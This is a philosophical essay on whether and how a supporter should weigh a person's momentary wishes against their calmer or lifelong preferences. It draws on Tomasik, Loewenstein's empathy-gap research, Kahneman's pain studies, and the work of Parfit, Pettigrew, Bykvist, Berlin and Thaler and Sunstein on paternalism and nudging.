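Tomasik imagines a man who agrees to a ten-minute ordeal for the sake of a later reward. During the worst half minute, agony and terror overwhelm him and he wishes he had never agreed. For the other nine and a half minutes, he thinks the bargain is worth it, and presumably he also thinks so while enjoying the reward. On the strict version of what Tomasik calls consent-based negative utilitarianism, the bargain is still bad, however large the reward, because the moments of unbearable agony take precedence over all the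 others.

The weak version gives these moments priority, but not absolute priority. Tomasik pictures a life as a series of arrows, pointing up when the person endorses their existence and down when they reject it, with longer arrows for stronger feelings. Downward arrows count for much more than upward ones, but enough upward ones can outweigh them.

We can use the same arrows for the ordeal. Suppose the man gets an upward arrow of length 1 for each of the 19 half minutes in which he accepts the bargain, and a downward arrow of length 10 for the worst half minute. If all arrows count equally, acceptance wins by 19 to 10, but if downward arrows count three times as much, rejection wins by 30 to 19. A large enough reward could then reverse the result again, because he would be glad of the bargain while he enjoyed the reward.

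Those arrow lengths are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could do much better. Somebody has to decide how long an arrow for terror should be compared with one for mild satisfaction, and Tomasik argues that there is no neutral way to decide. At most, the weak version makes that value judgement explicit.

The strict version avoids most of the arithmetic, but oddly, it can require a supporter to override what the man wants at the moment he asks. When he signs up, he is calm and wants to go ahead, yet a supporter who applies the strict rule and foresees the worst half minute must refuse him. This refusal is paternalistic, and it is hard paternalism if he knows what is coming.

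In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, the philosopher Toby Ord objected that negative utilitarians would forbid trades that everyone involved wants to make, such as accepting 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness. Tomasik's consent-based view allows the trade if the person still agrees to it while suffering. The person is then a volunteer throughout, much like someone who chooses to suffer for another's benefit.

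Simon Knutsson (2016), replying to Ord, doubts that everyday examples such as going to the gym exchange suffering for happiness, since exercise also prevents much suffering. He offers a clearer case: a man who can already afford a decent sparkling wine lets a medical company make him ill for a short time in return for money, which he spends on champagne. Knutsson finds it reasonable to call this imprudent. On the consent-based view, whether it is imprudent depends on whether the man still thinks the champagne is worth it while he is ill. Knutsson also points out that any form of utilitarianism will sometimes override people's opinions about their own good, unless it defines their good by those opinions or preferences.

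### Can one bad moment condemn a whole life?

Most people have at least brief moments of wishing they didn't exist, perhaps because they are depressed or in pain. Tomasik accepts in the Reducing Suffering essay that, on the strict version, a single such moment makes the whole life bad on balance. He finds this too strict when the moments are rare, short, and caused by a passing mood.

He is much less willing to compromise about torture or horrific injury. If someone in unbearable physical pain desperately wishes, for more than a fleeting moment, that their life had never happened, he thinks it unfair for their happier self at other times to impose that pain on them. He imagines the sufferer asking the happier self, "How dare you?" But he concedes that the happier self could ask the same question of a sufferer who would have prevented their whole life.

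This second complaint seems strong in the ordeal case. Suppose the worst half minute comes at the end, and a supporter stops the procedure just as that half minute begins. The man has then been through nine and a half minutes of pain for nothing, and an hour later he could fairly ask why he lost the reward over thirty seconds of terror.

In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Magnus Vinding considers the possibility that someone might experience a pleasure so great that, while it lasts, they judge it to outweigh even the worst suffering. This contradicts the judgment of a person who finds their suffering too bad for any happiness to outweigh, so judgments made during an experience can't always be authoritative if both cases occur. Vinding thinks one can reasonably doubt that such pleasures exist. But people who side with the sufferer would presumably still do so if such pleasures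 did exist, so they can't be relying only on the principle that the person in the moment knows best.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who also writes on ethics, applies the objection to people in terrible conditions who want to live, such as prisoners in a Nazi concentration camp who would eventually escape. Shulman, quoted in the Reducing Suffering essay, argues that killing them to spare them the suffering would not be helping them for their own sakes. It would be "choosing to be their enemy by only selectively attending to their concerns."

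Tomasik replies that if a prisoner was glad to exist at every moment, the consent-based view leads to the same conclusion as Shulman's. If the prisoner wished at some moment never to have been born, then the prisoner's own wishes conflict, and someone who supports the wish from that moment is no more an enemy than someone who supports the wishes from the others. Anyone who finds it too extreme to let one fleeting moment decide the matter can adopt the weak version.

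This answers the charge that the view ignores what prisoners want, but Shulman's word "selectively" still applies to the strict version. Some of the prisoner's wishes must be overridden, but that doesn't explain why it should always be the wish to live. Tomasik is also mainly discussing whether it is good for a life to come into existence, not what to do for someone who is already alive. A prisoner who wished last night that he had never been born, but wants to survive this morning, is not asking anyone to kill him, and a supporter who follows his present wish will help him escape.

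### What calm people get wrong about heated states, and the reverse

If neither side has authority by default, it matters which is better informed. In *Out of Control* (1996), George Loewenstein argued that calm people badly underestimate the force of what he called visceral factors, such as hunger, pain, fear and craving. People give these too little weight when they expect to feel them, and over time they forget how strongly they felt them.

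Loewenstein's evidence includes a 1984 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski of pregnant women's plans for anaesthesia, the same choice that interested Schelling. A majority said in advance that they wanted to avoid it, and most of those changed their minds once labour began. None changed their minds before then. Loewenstein thinks some would have if the cause were simply that people discount the future too steeply. Women who had previously given birth also reversed their decisions. Some of the women may have foreseen the pain accurately and hoped to hold out anyway, so the reversals don't prove that they had misjudged it.

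An experiment with ice water separates the two explanations better. Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, offered 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois 15 deals, each paying $1, $3 or $5 for keeping a hand in near-freezing water for between one and nine minutes. Most participants had already done this for 30 seconds, either a few moments or a week earlier. These participants accepted an average of 4.2 deals. A comparison group, who had seen the bucket and heard the procedure described, accepted an average of 9.9.

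The comparison group was small, but the gap was very large, even though the two groups gave almost the same ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was or would be. People who had never felt the water could apparently rate the pain accurately without grasping what it would mean to them. *Hot-cold empathy gaps and the grounds of authenticity* (Helton and Register, 2023) argues more generally that when people predict by projecting their current state, they don't usually gain knowledge, even if the prediction turns out to be accurate.

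Some participants remembered the cold less reliably than others. Read and Loewenstein told one group that the experiment was about manual dexterity, to distract them from the cold. In that group, those who chose immediately afterwards accepted 2.6 deals, while those who chose a week later accepted 5.6. The delay made little difference among people who had concentrated on the sensation. A patient who is grateful afterwards for a painful treatment may therefore be grateful partly because he has forgotten how it felt, though this may not be true of every patient.

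All this favours the momentary wish, but people in heated states also make mistakes. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Changing Places*, call both kinds of mistake empathy gaps. Hungry people, for example, may think a large piece of chocolate cake would still tempt them after a big meal. There is less evidence for mistakes made in heated states, which Van Boven and colleagues attribute to researchers' interest in problems like addiction, where the calm person's mistakes matter more.

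Strong feelings also narrow what people care about. Loewenstein cites reports from cocaine addicts that during a binge their loved ones, and even survival, lose all significance, much as in Vinding's example of an imaginary pleasure. Interrogators exploit the same effect, and Loewenstein notes that exhausted prisoners may give up years of freedom for an extra hour of sleep or a glass of water. Siding with what such a prisoner wants at the moment would mean that his lawyer should help him sign the confession.

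A person in pain is probably the best judge of how bad the pain is, but a poor judge of how much everything else matters. This is a problem for Tomasik's view, because "I wish I had never been born" is also a judgement about everything else. It is less of a problem when the person only wants the pain to stop.

Supporters have empathy gaps too, since they are usually calm when they decide. Van Boven and colleagues describe a survey at a university gym about three hikers lost without food or water. Among people about to exercise, 57% thought that thirst would bother the hikers more than hunger. Among those who had just exercised, and were thirsty themselves, 88% did. Supporters can also overestimate a person's misery. The review *The economics of decision-making in dementia care and related life-limiting illness* reports that people who decide for a patient tend to rate the patient's quality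 of life lower than the patient does.

### Which trial would you repeat?

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) provides the best-known evidence against deciding which preference to support by asking the person for an overall verdict once the experience is over.

In one experiment, 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept the hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial added 30 seconds, during which the water gradually warmed to about 15 °C. The students rated their discomfort at about 8.4 on a dial from 0 to 14 after the first minute of either trial. Their discomfort fell by an average of 2.65 points during the extra 30 seconds, though most still found that period unpleasant.

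The students then chose which trial to repeat, and 22 of the 32 chose the long one. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 did. The preference came almost entirely from students whose discomfort had clearly fallen at the end. Of these, 17 chose the long trial and 4 chose the short one. On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but they remembered it as the easier one. Kahneman and colleagues think that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its end, and mostly ignore how long it lasted. They call the choice a mistake, and doubt that anyone offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would have kept his hand in the water.

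Colonoscopy patients showed the same pattern. Their procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but the length had no significant effect on how bad they later said the procedures were. It had no effect on the doctors' and nurses' judgements either, so a supporter who watches the whole procedure won't necessarily judge it better than the patient does.

The experiment shows that people with first-hand experience can sincerely prefer more pain to less. A supporter should therefore be wary of treating "I'd do it again" as proof that the ordeal was worth it. But the stakes were small, and the students were only comparing one pain with another. Their choices don't show that people are wrong to be glad they had a painful operation that saved their lives.

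The experiment also does not directly favour the momentary wish. No student could feel the total pain at any one moment, so somebody has to add the moments up, and people seem to do this better in advance. When Read and Loewenstein offered their deals, participants were much less willing to accept the longer ones. People planning an ordeal may therefore account properly for how long it will last but underestimate how much it will hurt.

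Kahneman and colleagues ask whether a doctor should be allowed to add a period of milder pain to the end of a procedure solely to leave the patient with a better memory of it. Few patients would agree to this if someone described it beforehand, but patients who had been through both versions would generally choose the longer one. The researchers suspect there is no simple answer to which preference should prevail.

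### Withdrawing consent halfway

Doctors and researchers already give people a say while they are enduring a procedure or experiment. The Nuremberg Code, which American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, says that research subjects must be free to end an experiment if they reach a physical or mental state in which continuing seems impossible. In ordinary medicine, patients who can make the decision can withdraw consent during a procedure, even if they signed a consent form that morning.

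The limits on siding with what a person wants at the moment are fairly well understood. In its 2009 guide to consent, England's Department of Health advised doctors whose patient objects during treatment to stop if at all possible, find out what is wrong, and explain what will happen if the treatment isn't finished. An apparent objection may only be a cry of pain, and the patient may agree to go on after some reassurance. If stopping would endanger the patient's life, the doctor may be entitled to continue until the danger has passed.

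Pain, panic and shock can also leave a patient unable to make the decision at all. But a doctor who wants to finish could easily use this exception to override any request to stop, by saying that the patient is in too much pain to think. It helps to ask whether the patient understands what stopping would mean. Someone who says "Stop, I know I'll have to come back next week" clearly does.

The right to withdraw is narrower than Tomasik's strict rule because it doesn't prevent anyone from starting. With this right, the man in Tomasik's example could begin the ordeal and end it whenever he liked. The right also only entitles people to make others stop, so a woman in labour can use it to end an examination but not to obtain nitrous oxide. It exists partly to protect patients from doctors and researchers who have their own reasons for wanting to finish, which would be a good reason to have it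 even if momentary wishes were often mistaken.

Experimenters can make withdrawal less necessary by letting people sample the pain first. Kahneman and colleagues had their students put both hands in the cold water for five seconds before agreeing to take part. Experimenters can also let people stop early but pay them less than those who finish. In the ice-water experiment, anyone who took their hand out early lost the bonus but kept the basic $10.

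A supporter could run Tomasik's ordeal on the same terms, but would still have to decide what to do when the man begs to stop during the worst half minute. If the procedure can be paused, the supporter can pause it and ask him again once he has calmed down. If it can't, waiting to see whether he still wants to stop means making him endure the half minute he is trying to escape.

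## How could preferences held at different times be weighed against each other?

Suppose a woman leaves her diaries with a friend, and at ten different moments she has a preference about what the friend should do with them. At nine of these moments, she mildly prefers that the friend keep them (option A). At the other, the sixth, she is so ashamed of what she wrote that she badly wants the friend to burn them (option B). Let each mild preference have a strength of 2 and the strong one a strength of 15.

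A wins by nine to one if the friend counts moments, and by 18 to 15 if the friend adds up strengths. A friend who gives priority to the strongest single claim, much as Tomasik does for moments of unbearable suffering, will burn the diaries. A friend who acts only when every moment agrees gets no answer, so in practice the diaries stay on the shelf and A wins by default.

### Present aims or a whole life

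In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit set out the present-aim theory, on which people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the aims they have now. On this theory, the woman has most reason at the sixth moment to want the diaries burned, and at any other moment to want them kept. Parfit used the theory against people who think it rational to pursue their own interests over a whole life. They ask why they should care about anyone else's aims, and Parfit thought one could equally ask why they should care today about aims they will only have in twenty years.

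The theory is about the woman's own reasons, but a friend could adopt it on her behalf by doing whatever she wants at the time. This works well enough for choices she can reverse. But burning is permanent, so a single request is enough, even if she would have objected at many other times. The theory also lets people sabotage their later selves. A man who despises idleness could rationally save too little for his old age, so that he can't afford to retire when he later wants to.

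One alternative is to count every time equally. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain, but not merely because it comes sooner. In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) applies this impartiality to preferences. Bricker's prudent person tries to satisfy their past, present and future preferences, considering how strongly and for how long they hold each one.

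Adding up a person's preferences over a lifetime can give the wrong answer when a choice affects how long that person lives. Bricker describes a man with incurable cancer who could die now, at 50, or live one more year while his mind and body deteriorate. Throughout his life, he thinks such a year has no value. Suppose he rates the shorter life at 101 and the longer one at 100 in every year he lives. The longer life contains 51 years of ratings, so its total is higher, at 5,100 to 5,050, even though he never prefers it. Bricker avoids this by averaging the ratings over the man's life, which gives the shorter life 101 and the longer one 100.

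Counting every time equally also means counting past preferences. Bricker imagines an author who has always wanted above all to write a masterpiece and be famous after his death. He finishes the book as he is dying, then calmly decides that he doesn't care about fame and would rather not publish. If his earlier preferences count, decades of ambition could easily outweigh his last wish. Bricker thinks a temporally neutral view has to count them, but mentions another version of prudence that ignores past preferences and would leave the book unpublished.

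Some apparent conflicts disappear once a supporter knows what a desire depends on. A diner who orders a huge meal may want dessert afterwards only if he still wants it by then, so skipping it when he is full frustrates no earlier preference. The author's ambition didn't depend on his continuing to have it. Bricker supposes that if someone had asked him in his youth whether to leave the decision to his altered older self, he would have answered, "definitely not!" A supporter can often ask a real person whether they would want a desire fulfilled even if they later lost it.

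### Wanting something now for later

The philosopher R. M. Hare used a more general version of this distinction. A thirsty man's desire to drink now is a "now-for-now" preference. A thirty-year-old's wish to be fit at sixty is "now-for-then", and her preferences at sixty about her life at that age are "then-for-then". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, Hare considered it an unresolved question which preferences moral thinking should take into account. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes his provisional answer that people should have an overriding preference now for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. If a now-for-then preference conflicts with these, it gives way.

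This rule can reverse the result of the plain sum in the diary case. If the friend burns the diaries at the sixth moment, they still exist during the first five, so the woman has what she wants at those moments. Her early wish that they continue to exist later is a now-for-then preference, so the rule excludes it. That leaves 15 for burning them and 8 against, 2 for each of the last four moments, so B wins.

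Hare's rule is appealing because nobody has to live by wishes they have outgrown, such as vows taken at twenty. But Hajdin points out that the rule can easily look ad hoc. The overriding preference it requires is itself a now-for-then preference, one a person has now about later times, so Hare seems to need that one to count so that he can discount the rest.

The rule also leaves out much of what people care about. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) gives the example of wanting to be honest and healthy in future, even in a future where one has become dishonest and lazy. A friend who respected this wish only while it lasted would miss its point. The rule also gives no independent weight to the dieter's wish at breakfast not to eat cake that evening. A supporter could still hide the cake, but only for the sake of what the dieter will want the next morning.

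### Unequal weights

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, treats a person as something like a group whose members take turns making decisions. In his example, a person deciding whether to adopt a child currently prefers a life of close friendships and helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, but knows that as a parent he would prefer parenthood. On Pettigrew's approach, the person should value each outcome by a weighted average of how his past, present and future selves value it.

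Preferences held at different times need not get equal weight. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew argued that a self generally deserves more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one by memories, beliefs and shared values. Past selves deserve some weight because the present self benefits from their sacrifices. For example, a woman whose younger self worked hard and saved up to have a child should give some weight to what that younger self wanted.

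Small differences in weight can decide the result. With equal weights, each moment in the diary case gets 10% and A wins. If the ashamed moment gets 12% and the other nine share the rest equally, B wins by 1.80 to 1.76. Nobody could measure these weights to within two percentage points, and Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few strict limits on them. The weights also shift because they depend on closeness to the present self. At the sixth moment the ashamed self is the present one, so it probably gets much more than 12%, and the friend burns diaries that the woman would have kept at the seventh.

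A weighted sum of preferences can lead to inconsistent choices even if the weights never change. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows this with a procrastinator who has two aims. Playing for a day is worth 0.5, and each day of delay halves its value. Working for a day is worth 0.3, but loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Each aim is consistent on its own. If the procrastinator adds the two together, working every day is worth 3.00, playing today and working ever after is worth 3.20, and playing for two days before working is worth 3.18. So the best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the sums are the same tomorrow, so he plays again, and by repeating this he ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

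Pitis, a computer scientist writing about artificial agents that serve several aims or people, proves that this problem is general. If the aims discount the future at different rates, no fixed weighted sum of them can be guaranteed to stay consistent over time. Keeping a record solves the problem, because the value of playing today can then depend on whether the person has already had his day off. A supporter who tries to balance someone's impatient and patient aims should therefore remember how far the impatient ones have already been satisfied.

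### Acting only when the selves agree

Pettigrew discusses a unanimity rule, which avoids weights altogether. Under this rule, people choose the plan they will consider best at all times, if there is one. He applies it to someone who, at one o'clock, wants to spend five minutes on social media and would rather stay off it completely than spend half an hour there. But this person knows that once they log on, they will want the half hour. No plan is best at both times, so the rule doesn't settle what they should do.

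But both before and after logging on, he prefers five minutes to none. A friend who can cut off the connection at 1:05 therefore shouldn't confiscate the phone at one o'clock, since both selves would like that less. Agreement between the two selves can rule out bad options even when it doesn't determine which of the others is best.

Agreement is less reliable when the options are whole lives. Suppose a woman could become a teacher, a nurse or a sailor, and that each career would change her tastes. As a teacher she would rank the careers, from best to worst, as sailing, teaching, nursing; as a nurse, teaching, nursing, sailing; and as a sailor, nursing, sailing, teaching. The teacher and the nurse agree that teaching is better than nursing, the nurse and the sailor that nursing is better than sailing, and the sailor and the teacher that sailing is better than teaching. Bykvist uses rankings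 with this pattern to show that such agreements can form a circle, in which every option is worse than another.

### When the choice decides who will judge it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) describes someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and will wish they were married if they don't. A supporter can't weigh a fixed list of this person's selves, because the choice whether to marry determines which selves there will be.

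Bykvist's later paper shows that two natural principles can contradict each other in such cases. The scores below are his, applied here to marriage. A positive number means she likes a life, a negative number means she dislikes it, and zero means she is indifferent.

| | Her view of the single life | Her view of the married life |
|---|---|---|
| If she stays single | 0 | −2 |
| If she marries | 8 | 6 |

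Suppose a woman would prefer the single life whether or not she married. The single life then seems better for her. But she would like her life if she married and be indifferent to it if she stayed single. If a life is good for someone when they like it while living it, the married life is good for her and the single life isn't, so the single life can't be better for her.

Bykvist gives up the first principle. On his view, a supporter should compare two lives only by how the person would feel about each while leading it, which here means comparing 0 with 6. A simpler case shows the appeal of this view. Suppose someone would hate both of two lives equally (−20 each) if he led the first, and love both equally (20 each) if he led the second. He would have no preference between them in either life, yet a friend would obviously want him to lead the second.

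Bricker reached much the same conclusion in 1980. He imagines a would-be philosopher whose only job offer is in rural Wyoming. Otherwise, he would drive a taxi in New York. The man hates the idea of living in the country, but if he went, he would soon prefer rodeos to symphonies and be far more satisfied with his life than he would be driving a taxi. Bricker thinks it would be prudent for him to go.

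The same reasoning seems to imply that people should take a pill that would make them completely content with whatever happens. Bricker answers that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences amounts to death, so the contented person wouldn't be the one who took the pill. This may be right about the pill, but religious conversion and parenthood also change people deeply, and Bricker admits that survival may be a matter of degree. The worry is more serious if a supporter provides the pill.

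Voorhoeve's example of Paul, a struggling artist, raises a similar doubt without involving drugs. Paul rates his present life 0.8, but if he became a successful banker, he would rate that life 1. If those scores are comparable, Bykvist's rule implies that he should go to business school. Voorhoeve objects that judging the change by Paul's future preferences neglects his present interest in shaping what he will come to care about. But judging it by his present preferences means assessing his life as a banker by values he would no longer hold.

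### How strong is a 15?

Most of these rules need a common scale for preferences held at different times. A friend could see what the woman would be willing, at the sixth moment, to give up or risk to have the diaries burned. The friend would then know how strongly she wants this compared with other things she wants at that moment, but not compared with what she wants at the seventh.

Suppose we increase all the sixth moment's scores by half. She would make the same choices and take the same gambles at that moment, because the scores stay in the same proportion to each other. But the score for burning the diaries rises from 15 to 22.5, which is more than the 18 on the other side. Any increase of more than a fifth would reverse the result.

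Economists face the same problem when they compare different people. If Ann would pay more than Bob for a concert ticket, she may want it more, or she may care less about money. Bricker concedes that his theory has to assume that preferences can meaningfully be compared across times, and also between the different people someone might become. He sees the second assumption as no more serious than the first, because a person can vary as much within one life as between possible lives.

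Voorhoeve's method creates a common scale by stipulating that a person's best outcome scores 1 and their worst scores 0. If keeping and burning the diaries were the only two outcomes, the outcome preferred at each moment would score 1 and the other 0. The totals would be nine to one, the same as in a majority vote, and the difference between mild liking and intense shame would be lost. Including more outcomes would restore some of that difference, but the method would still treat the best outcome in a year when the person felt mildly as mattering exactly as much as the best outcome in a year when they felt strongly.

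However, a supporter comparing one person's wishes at different times has some evidence that is harder to get when comparing different people's wishes. The woman can remember both moments and say which wish was stronger. She probably still shows distress in the same ways, so a friend who has known her for years can tell an ordinary bad mood from something worse. The comparison is easiest when the two moments are close together and little else about her has changed.

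Memory is fallible, though, as the ice-water experiment showed. Many mothers remember that childbirth hurt but can't recall how the pain felt. A person could instead compare each year's wishes only with the previous year's, and link these comparisons to weigh wishes held many years apart. But if each comparison overstated the earlier wish by 2%, ten of them together would overstate it by about 22%, enough to reverse the result in the diary case.

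So a friend who trusts the plain sum should be much more confident about a result of 18 to 3 than one of 18 to 15, because a close result depends mostly on the choice of scale.

### Caring more about the later self than the person does

*Paternalism can be kind, just not to present-you*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that a paternalist doesn't need to know what is good for you better than you do. It is enough that they care more about your future self, relative to your present self, than you do. A supporter could therefore agree with you about all the facts, and about how strong every feeling will be, and still want to overrule you. This answers the usual libertarian objection to paternalism, that nobody else can be expected to know better than you what is good for you.

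Suppose a young woman can enjoy something worth 10 units now but will lose 15 units in twenty years as a result. If she discounts the future at 5% a year, she counts the loss as 15 ÷ 1.05²⁰, or about 5.7, and accepts. A supporter who discounts her future at 1% a year counts the loss as about 12.3 and objects. Anyone with a discount rate below about 2% would object. As in Rasmusen's example, no preference reverses, so the woman isn't giving in to temptation.

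The author thinks this could justify policies such as discouraging smoking or requiring people to save for retirement. The author often finds such policies distasteful but can't oppose them all, believing that a valuable experience matters equally whenever it happens. Since we don't let people harm their children or strangers just because they care little about them, the author asks why a young woman should have unrestricted freedom to hurt the sixty-year-old who will one day live in her body.

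This argument is coherent and avoids the arrogance of claiming to know what someone will enjoy. But it works only if the supporter's lower rate is the right one, and supporters may be patient only because they aren't the ones waiting. The author quotes La Rochefoucauld, "We all have strength enough to bear the misfortunes of others", and adds that we can bear their delayed gratification too. It is easier to keep a friend on a diet than to stick to one's own. The author uses this to explain why paternalists are often more patient on other people's behalf, but it is also a good reason to distrust them. A supporter who insists on 1% for the young woman should at least be willing to use 1% when planning their own retirement.

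Sidgwick's impartiality gives a better reason for a low rate, since pain hurts just as much when it comes later. It also requires the supporter to ask why the woman discounts the future. She may doubt that the harm will happen, because she could die first or someone could find a cure. If the chance of suffering it is 60%, the expected harm is 9 units, and even a supporter who gives the future full weight should let her go ahead.

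The supporter shouldn't simply side with the older woman either, since she may be just as biased towards her own time. Suppose the loss were only 8 units. If both times count equally, the 10 units of enjoyment outweigh it. But if the older woman discounts the past at 5% a year, she counts that enjoyment as only 3.8 units and complains about a choice that was worthwhile overall.

### Can people wrong their future selves?

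Parfit went further and suggested that great imprudence may be morally wrong. He imagined a boy who takes up smoking, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. Parfit believed that psychological connections, such as memory, intention and character, are what matter in survival, and that they usually weaken over time. The boy may therefore not be irrational to care less about his distant future. But the weaker the connections are, the more his future self is like another person, and it would be wrong to risk giving another person a painful early death. Parfit concluded that people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others, and that this strengthens the case for preventing great imprudence.

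A weak connection between the boy and the old man he will become therefore has opposite effects in the two theories. In Pettigrew's average, it is a reason for the boy to give the old man's preferences less weight. In Parfit's argument, it is a reason for other people to protect the old man. The two views are consistent because Pettigrew asks how the boy should choose for himself, while Parfit asks what the boy may do to someone who is almost another person. But a supporter who wants to act for the boy's sake has to decide which question to answer.

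The comparison with other people can't be exact. The woman in the earlier example gains 10 units now and loses 8 later. If a stranger bore the loss instead, it would normally be wrong for her to go ahead without asking, even though she would gain more than the stranger lost. Hardly anyone thinks she wrongs herself by making the same trade within her own life. People make similar trades when they take out student loans or play sports that will probably hurt their knees. Parfit's claim is more plausible because he limits it to great imprudence, where someone risks terrible harm for very little benefit.

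Others have since developed the idea. In *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, Viganò (2023) treats prudence as a set of moral requirements towards one's present and future selves. In *Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, Van Oosterum uses Parfit's argument against Michael Cholbi's account of why paternalism is wrong. Cholbi considers a recovered alcoholic who wants to protect her adult child from drink. She could censor everything about alcohol so that the child never thinks of drinking, make drinking look less attractive, or put alcohol out of reach. Cholbi thinks the first is the hardest to justify, because it interferes most deeply with the child's ability to decide what is worth pursuing.

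Van Oosterum replies that even this may not be wrong if it saves the child from liver failure and depression fifty years later. By then the child may be a very different person, so protecting that person is quite like protecting a third party. One could object that people own their future selves and are entitled to shape them, but Van Oosterum asks which self is the owner. Every choice is made by a self at a particular time, and it seems unfair for whichever self comes first to decide what later selves can become.

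This is a good reply to the claim of ownership, but it applies to supporters as well. A parent who censors a child's world also determines what the child's later selves can become. Van Oosterum ends with the more modest claim that the prospect of serious harm to a very different future self weakens the reason against interfering. He compares this with a discount at a café, which strengthens a coffee lover's reason to go in but gives no reason to someone who dislikes coffee. According to van Oosterum, the medical ethicist Dominic Wilkinson reached a similar view in 2023, that harm to a patient's future self can strengthen the case for intervening but doesn't settle whether to intervene.

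On this view, a friend would need a stronger justification for hiding cigarettes from a man of sixty-five than from a woman of twenty. If the man falls ill at seventy, he will be much the same person he is now, but by the time the woman falls ill, she may be a very different person.

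## Can true preferences be identified without relying on the supporter's own values?

In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin warned against claiming to know what somebody else really wants. People often think of freedom as self-mastery, in which a higher, reasoning self controls a lower, impulsive one. Berlin found this a natural way to talk, but he argued that once a ruler believes people's "real" selves want something different from what they say they want, he can ignore their stated wishes and bully them for the sake of those selves.

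Berlin accepted that it is sometimes justifiable to force people to do something for their own good, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to treat what a man would choose if he were different as what he has actually chosen. A doctor does this by telling a patient "Deep down, you agree with me" instead of admitting the disagreement and saying "I'm overruling you because I think you're wrong."

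The imposition charge is the objection that claims about someone's true preferences mostly express the values of whoever makes them. Suppose a supporter says that a smoker really wants to quit. The supporter takes the smoker's agreement as confirmation and attributes any disagreement to addiction. Since nothing the smoker says could count against the claim, the supporter can't have learned it from him. The supporter presumably believes it because they think smoking is bad. Supporters also rarely claim that a jogger really wants to stay on the sofa, which suggests that they tend to call a preference true when they approve of it.

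Hédoin (2015), in *Normative Economics and Paternalism*, discusses John Harsanyi's 1977 proposal that welfare economists count only people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned carefully. Harsanyi also wanted to exclude preferences based on sadism, resentment or malice, even though a sadist can know all the facts and reason perfectly well. His motive was decent, since he was asking what society should promote, not what is good for the sadist. But this second exclusion rests on disapproval, and nobody could tell from the final list of acceptable preferences which exclusions corrected errors.

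### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein tried to avoid relying on the supporter's values by making the person the judge. Their book *Nudge* (2008) recommends changing how options are presented, without removing any, to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". Their best-known example is a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't simply give customers what they would choose without her influence.

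But the customers' judgements may depend on the display too. Thaler and Sunstein get around this by calling a decision bad if people wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. The director should therefore work out what her customers would choose under those conditions, an approach called preference purification.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this makes sense only if each customer contains a rational agent with stable preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that economists reason as if such an agent existed, although psychologists have found nothing like it.

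Two experiments show how difficult it is to identify people's true preferences without relying on the supporter's own values. In one, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what price they would sell it. The median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Being told that you already own a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. In the other experiment, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy. How hungry someone is today is a bad reason to order either a Mars bar or an apple for next week, so the effect of hunger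 doesn't tell us which snack they truly prefer.

Infante and colleagues then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the information there is, but is otherwise just like Joe, an ordinary customer who takes whichever of cake and fruit is more prominent. SuperReasoner knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If those facts determine which is better for him, he will choose it wherever it is placed. But they may not, and then he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent one. He could decide always to take the fruit, for the sake of consistency, but then he would be inventing a preference, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along.

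This argument is convincing for cake and fruit, but some choices are mistakes by any standard the person has. Infante and colleagues accept, for example, that people would prefer to pay less for the same energy, even though many end up on a more expensive tariff.

In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles* (2016), Sugden raised a similar problem with Thaler and Sunstein's test that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". If the phrase refers to the judgement of an idealised chooser, the test covers many cases but does little to rule out paternalism. If it refers to what people acknowledge wanting, the test constrains paternalism more but covers far fewer cases.

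Sunstein (2017), in *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, replies that he and Thaler embrace paternalism, and that the test is meant to limit it. It works well for Luke, who has heart disease, forgets his pills and is glad when his doctor texts him. It also works for Ted, who wishes he had never started smoking and is glad of the horrible pictures that made him stop. But Sunstein admits that it doesn't settle what to do for Thomas, who is seriously ill and has no firm view about an operation. Thomas will have the operation if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing it, and refuse if she stresses what he could lose by having it, and he will be content either way. Because the test allows both nudges, Sunstein concedes that "there is no escaping at least some kind of welfarist analysis", meaning that the doctor must ask directly what would be good for Thomas. The test still rules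 out any nudge that Thomas would regret.

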